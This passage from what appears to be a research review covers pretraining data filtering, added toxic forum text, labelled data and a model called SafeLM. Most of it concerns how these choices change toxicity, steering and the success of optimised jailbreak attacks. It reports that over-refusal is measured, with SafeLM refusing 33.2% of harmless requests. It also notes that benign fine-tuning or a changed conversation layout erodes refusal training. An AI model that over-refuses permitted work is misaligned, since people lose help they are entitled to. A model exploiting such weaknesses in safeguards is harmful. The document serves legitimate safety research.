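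The final paper has eight sets of attacks, larger models and 95% confidence intervals. In it, late comments gave at least as much protection against attacks as comments throughout pretraining, which reverses the preliminary ranking. The confidence intervals cover only the choice of prompts. Minder and colleagues note that the intervals leave out errors by the judge, variation between training runs and the randomness of the five answers. The gap between the twins is therefore more uncertain than the published intervals imply.

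### Adding toxic forum text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of harmful text much more sharply in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They raised the forum's share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, any harm from the posts could not come from having less clean text.

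They expected the posts to help the model keep toxicity separate from other concepts. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. They measured the overlap, or entanglement, of feature i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over every other feature j

where each v is a direction of length one. The value is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data had a high entanglement, which fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it.

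The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each of the language model's 384 attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words. They did not measure entanglement in the language models. The classifiers were slightly more accurate in the model with 25% forum text, by an average of about 0.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.67 to 1.18). The researchers put more weight on the best heads, since steering uses only those, and the forum model had more heads with high accuracy.

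The researchers next tested whether the forum model's toxicity was easier to remove. They had the models continue 3,000 passages from the ToxiGen collection, some of them toxic, and an automated service rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. To reduce toxicity, they either put an instruction in the prompt or steered the 30 best heads away from the toxic direction. The last two columns give each model's error in predicting ordinary web text, which shows how much the treatment damaged the model.

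| Treatment | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% forum text | Error, clean model | Error, 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The forum model was more toxic than the clean model when untreated, but less toxic with any of the treatments. The benefit peaked at about 10% forum text and shrank beyond that.

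The same strength of steering damages the forum model more than the clean one, so a fair comparison should use strengths that do similar damage. Medium steering damages the forum model about as much as strong steering damages the clean one, and at those strengths the forum model is still far less toxic on these passages (8.2 against 19.8 for the clean model). But this advantage disappears on a second collection, Real Toxicity Prompts, where the forum model scores 14.3 and the clean one 13.3.

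The instruction to write respectful text had a more striking effect on the second collection, where it cut the forum model's toxicity from 46.1 to 24.8 but barely changed the clean model's, from 31.2 to 31.0. The clean model may not have learned enough about toxic text to avoid it. Training the models to produce preferred answers gave a similar result, with toxicity of 13.0 for the forum model and 29.7 for the clean model.

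Li and colleagues also attacked the two models with 200 prompts that an algorithm had optimised to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the forum model, so leaving out the forum gave no real protection. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. A gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in eight. Strong steering had also damaged the forum model more, which may have made it less able to give a harmful answer.

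These results show more about controlling a model trained on abusive text than about restoring an abusive persona. The clean model was trained on almost no toxic text and still scored 41.4 when it continued the ToxiGen passages, so some toxicity either survived or came from the passages. Nobody prompted it to write as a forum regular, with the slang, grudges and running jokes that would distinguish him from any other rude person.

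### SafeLM and labelled text

According to Minder and colleagues, Maini and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM by filtering web data, rewriting unsafe documents as safer narratives, adding examples of refusals and moral lessons, and marking harmful content with a special tag. *Deep Ignorance* found its own filtered models only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance.

In Minder's tests, SafeLM resisted attacks better than Minder's own small models, but it was trained on about ten times as much text. It also refused 33.2% of harmless requests that only sounded sensitive, compared with 13.6–17.2% for Minder's models, and scored lowest on the constitution test. With Minder's assistant training instead of its original one, SafeLM's base model refused only 17.3% of the harmless requests, but more attacks succeeded. Part of SafeLM's resistance therefore came from its original assistant training,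 which had made it more likely to refuse. Because SafeLM's developers changed so much at once, these results can't show what the filter contributed.

Labelling bad text instead of removing it is an older idea. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tagged pretraining text according to human preferences, so that a developer could later ask for the preferred kind. In the same year, Prabhumoye and colleagues tried two ways of labelling text by its toxicity. When Li and colleagues compared these with their own method, the two labelling methods reduced toxicity on the ToxiGen passages from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0. On the second collection, they reduced it only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. Labelling leaves the harmful text in the training data, so it relies on users being unable to ask for text with the harmful label.

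### Why filtering made so little difference

The reader who asked about error bars also suggested that the filter might be inaccurate. Minder's team agreed that their small classifier was far from perfect, and they later had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate samples of the text the classifier had flagged. Of the documents with the highest harm score, Claude gave only 2.7% the same score and rated 61% harmless or nearly so, including source code, safety data sheets and spam. Of those with the lowest score that counted as harmful, Claude rated 85% below the threshold. Together, these figures mean that at least three-fifths of the documents the filter removed were not harmful by its own definition.

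Removing harmless text wastes data but does not leave harmful text in place. The audit did not measure leakage, meaning harmful text that the filter missed, because it sampled only documents that the classifier had flagged. The filter also deliberately kept 8.2% of documents because the classifier had rated them only mildly harmful. A model could learn a good deal about rudeness, threats and dishonesty from those documents.

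Assistant training may have narrowed any gap that remained. The filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same 30,000 safety examples, many of them harmful requests paired with a proper reply, so the filtered model was also exposed to such requests. When the researchers varied the share of safety examples, attack success fell sharply once any were included and changed little beyond 5%. Replacing the replies in the persona's voice with ordinary replies to the same prompts raised the range of attack success for the smaller models from 13.9–19.4% to 35.1–43.7%, a larger effect than that of any difference in pretraining.

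But some effects of pretraining are still visible after assistant training. The models with the added persona resisted attacks better than either twin at every share of safety examples, including zero. If filtering had helped as much as the comments did, the tests would probably have detected it.

The models' small size is a less convincing explanation. The comments' benefit against attacks was about the same at both sizes, so there is no particular reason to expect filtering to start working against attacks in a somewhat larger model. A null result at 1.7 billion weights can still be misleading, since the comments' benefit in AI dilemmas grew from 2.2 points to 18.2 between the two sizes.

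The remaining explanation is that a model handles harmful text badly if it never learned what such text looks like. The clean model's failure to respond to an instruction about respectful language supports this. So does the result for a version of Minder's smaller model that learned from the comments on harmful documents but not from the documents themselves. It scored close to the model with no comments on the constitution test, so the comments taught it little without the text they were about. However, the filtered twin did no worse than the unfiltered one on the same test (30% against 26%), and its assistant training included harmful requests.

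The most likely explanation for these twin models' results is a combination of a crude filter, shared assistant training and differences too small for the tests to detect. There is no good evidence that filtering makes a model easier to attack. Minder's team also cautioned against extending their result to narrower filters, since removing specific dangerous knowledge had clearly worked in *Deep Ignorance*.

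### Compliance and persona

Attack success rates measure whether a model complies with a harmful request, which is a different matter from whether a removed persona has returned. Minder's judge model makes this plain, because its instructions are to score how much a reply would help someone cause harm. It ignores tone and fictional framing, and it gives a low score to advice that would not work. Applied to the trickster, those rules would score replies like this:

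| Reply to a request for a fraudulent letter | Counts as a successful attack | Has the trickster returned? |
|---|---|---|
| The usual polite assistant supplies a letter that would work | Yes | No |
| A charming liar proposes a scheme that would fail | No | His disposition has, but not his skill |
| A charming liar supplies a letter that would work | Yes | Probably |
| The assistant refuses and explains that fraud is a crime | No | No |

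The score therefore misses a model that plays a villain incompetently and counts one that complies without adopting a villain persona. It also depends on knowledge as well as willingness. If filtering left a model ignorant of fraud, its attack success rate could fall even though it had become just as willing to lie as an unfiltered model.

Minder's results after further training show that models can refuse harmful requests less often without any sign of a villain persona. The researchers trained each finished assistant on 60,000 samples of harmless chemistry teaching material. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples kept the rate at about 2%. Chemistry lessons contain no criminals to imitate, so the simplest explanation is that the further training partly undid the models'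 training to refuse.

Their values weakened as well, but the models trained on the comments throughout pretraining still scored higher than the others on the constitution test and in the AI dilemmas. In another test, the researchers used a different conversation layout from the one in assistant training. All five models became much less resistant to attacks, but their values, including their choices in moral dilemmas, barely changed.

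A better test would use a role-play prompt that works on the unfiltered model and score character and skill separately. It would put the trickster in a situation that doesn't test compliance, such as a dispute with a landlord, and record whether he lies for gain without being told to.

As a control, the tester should have both models play a harmless character that the filter did not remove, such as a pompous schoolmaster. If the filtered model played the schoolmaster as well as the unfiltered model did but played the trickster worse, the filter would have removed something specific to the trickster. If it played both badly, it might be poor at role-play in general.

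Running this test on the base models would avoid the refusal training that obscured the role-play results. Minder and colleagues have released their models, including copies saved during pretraining, so anyone could run it without training a new pair. But their filter was not designed to remove tricksters, so the tester would first have to search the filtered text to see how many remain.
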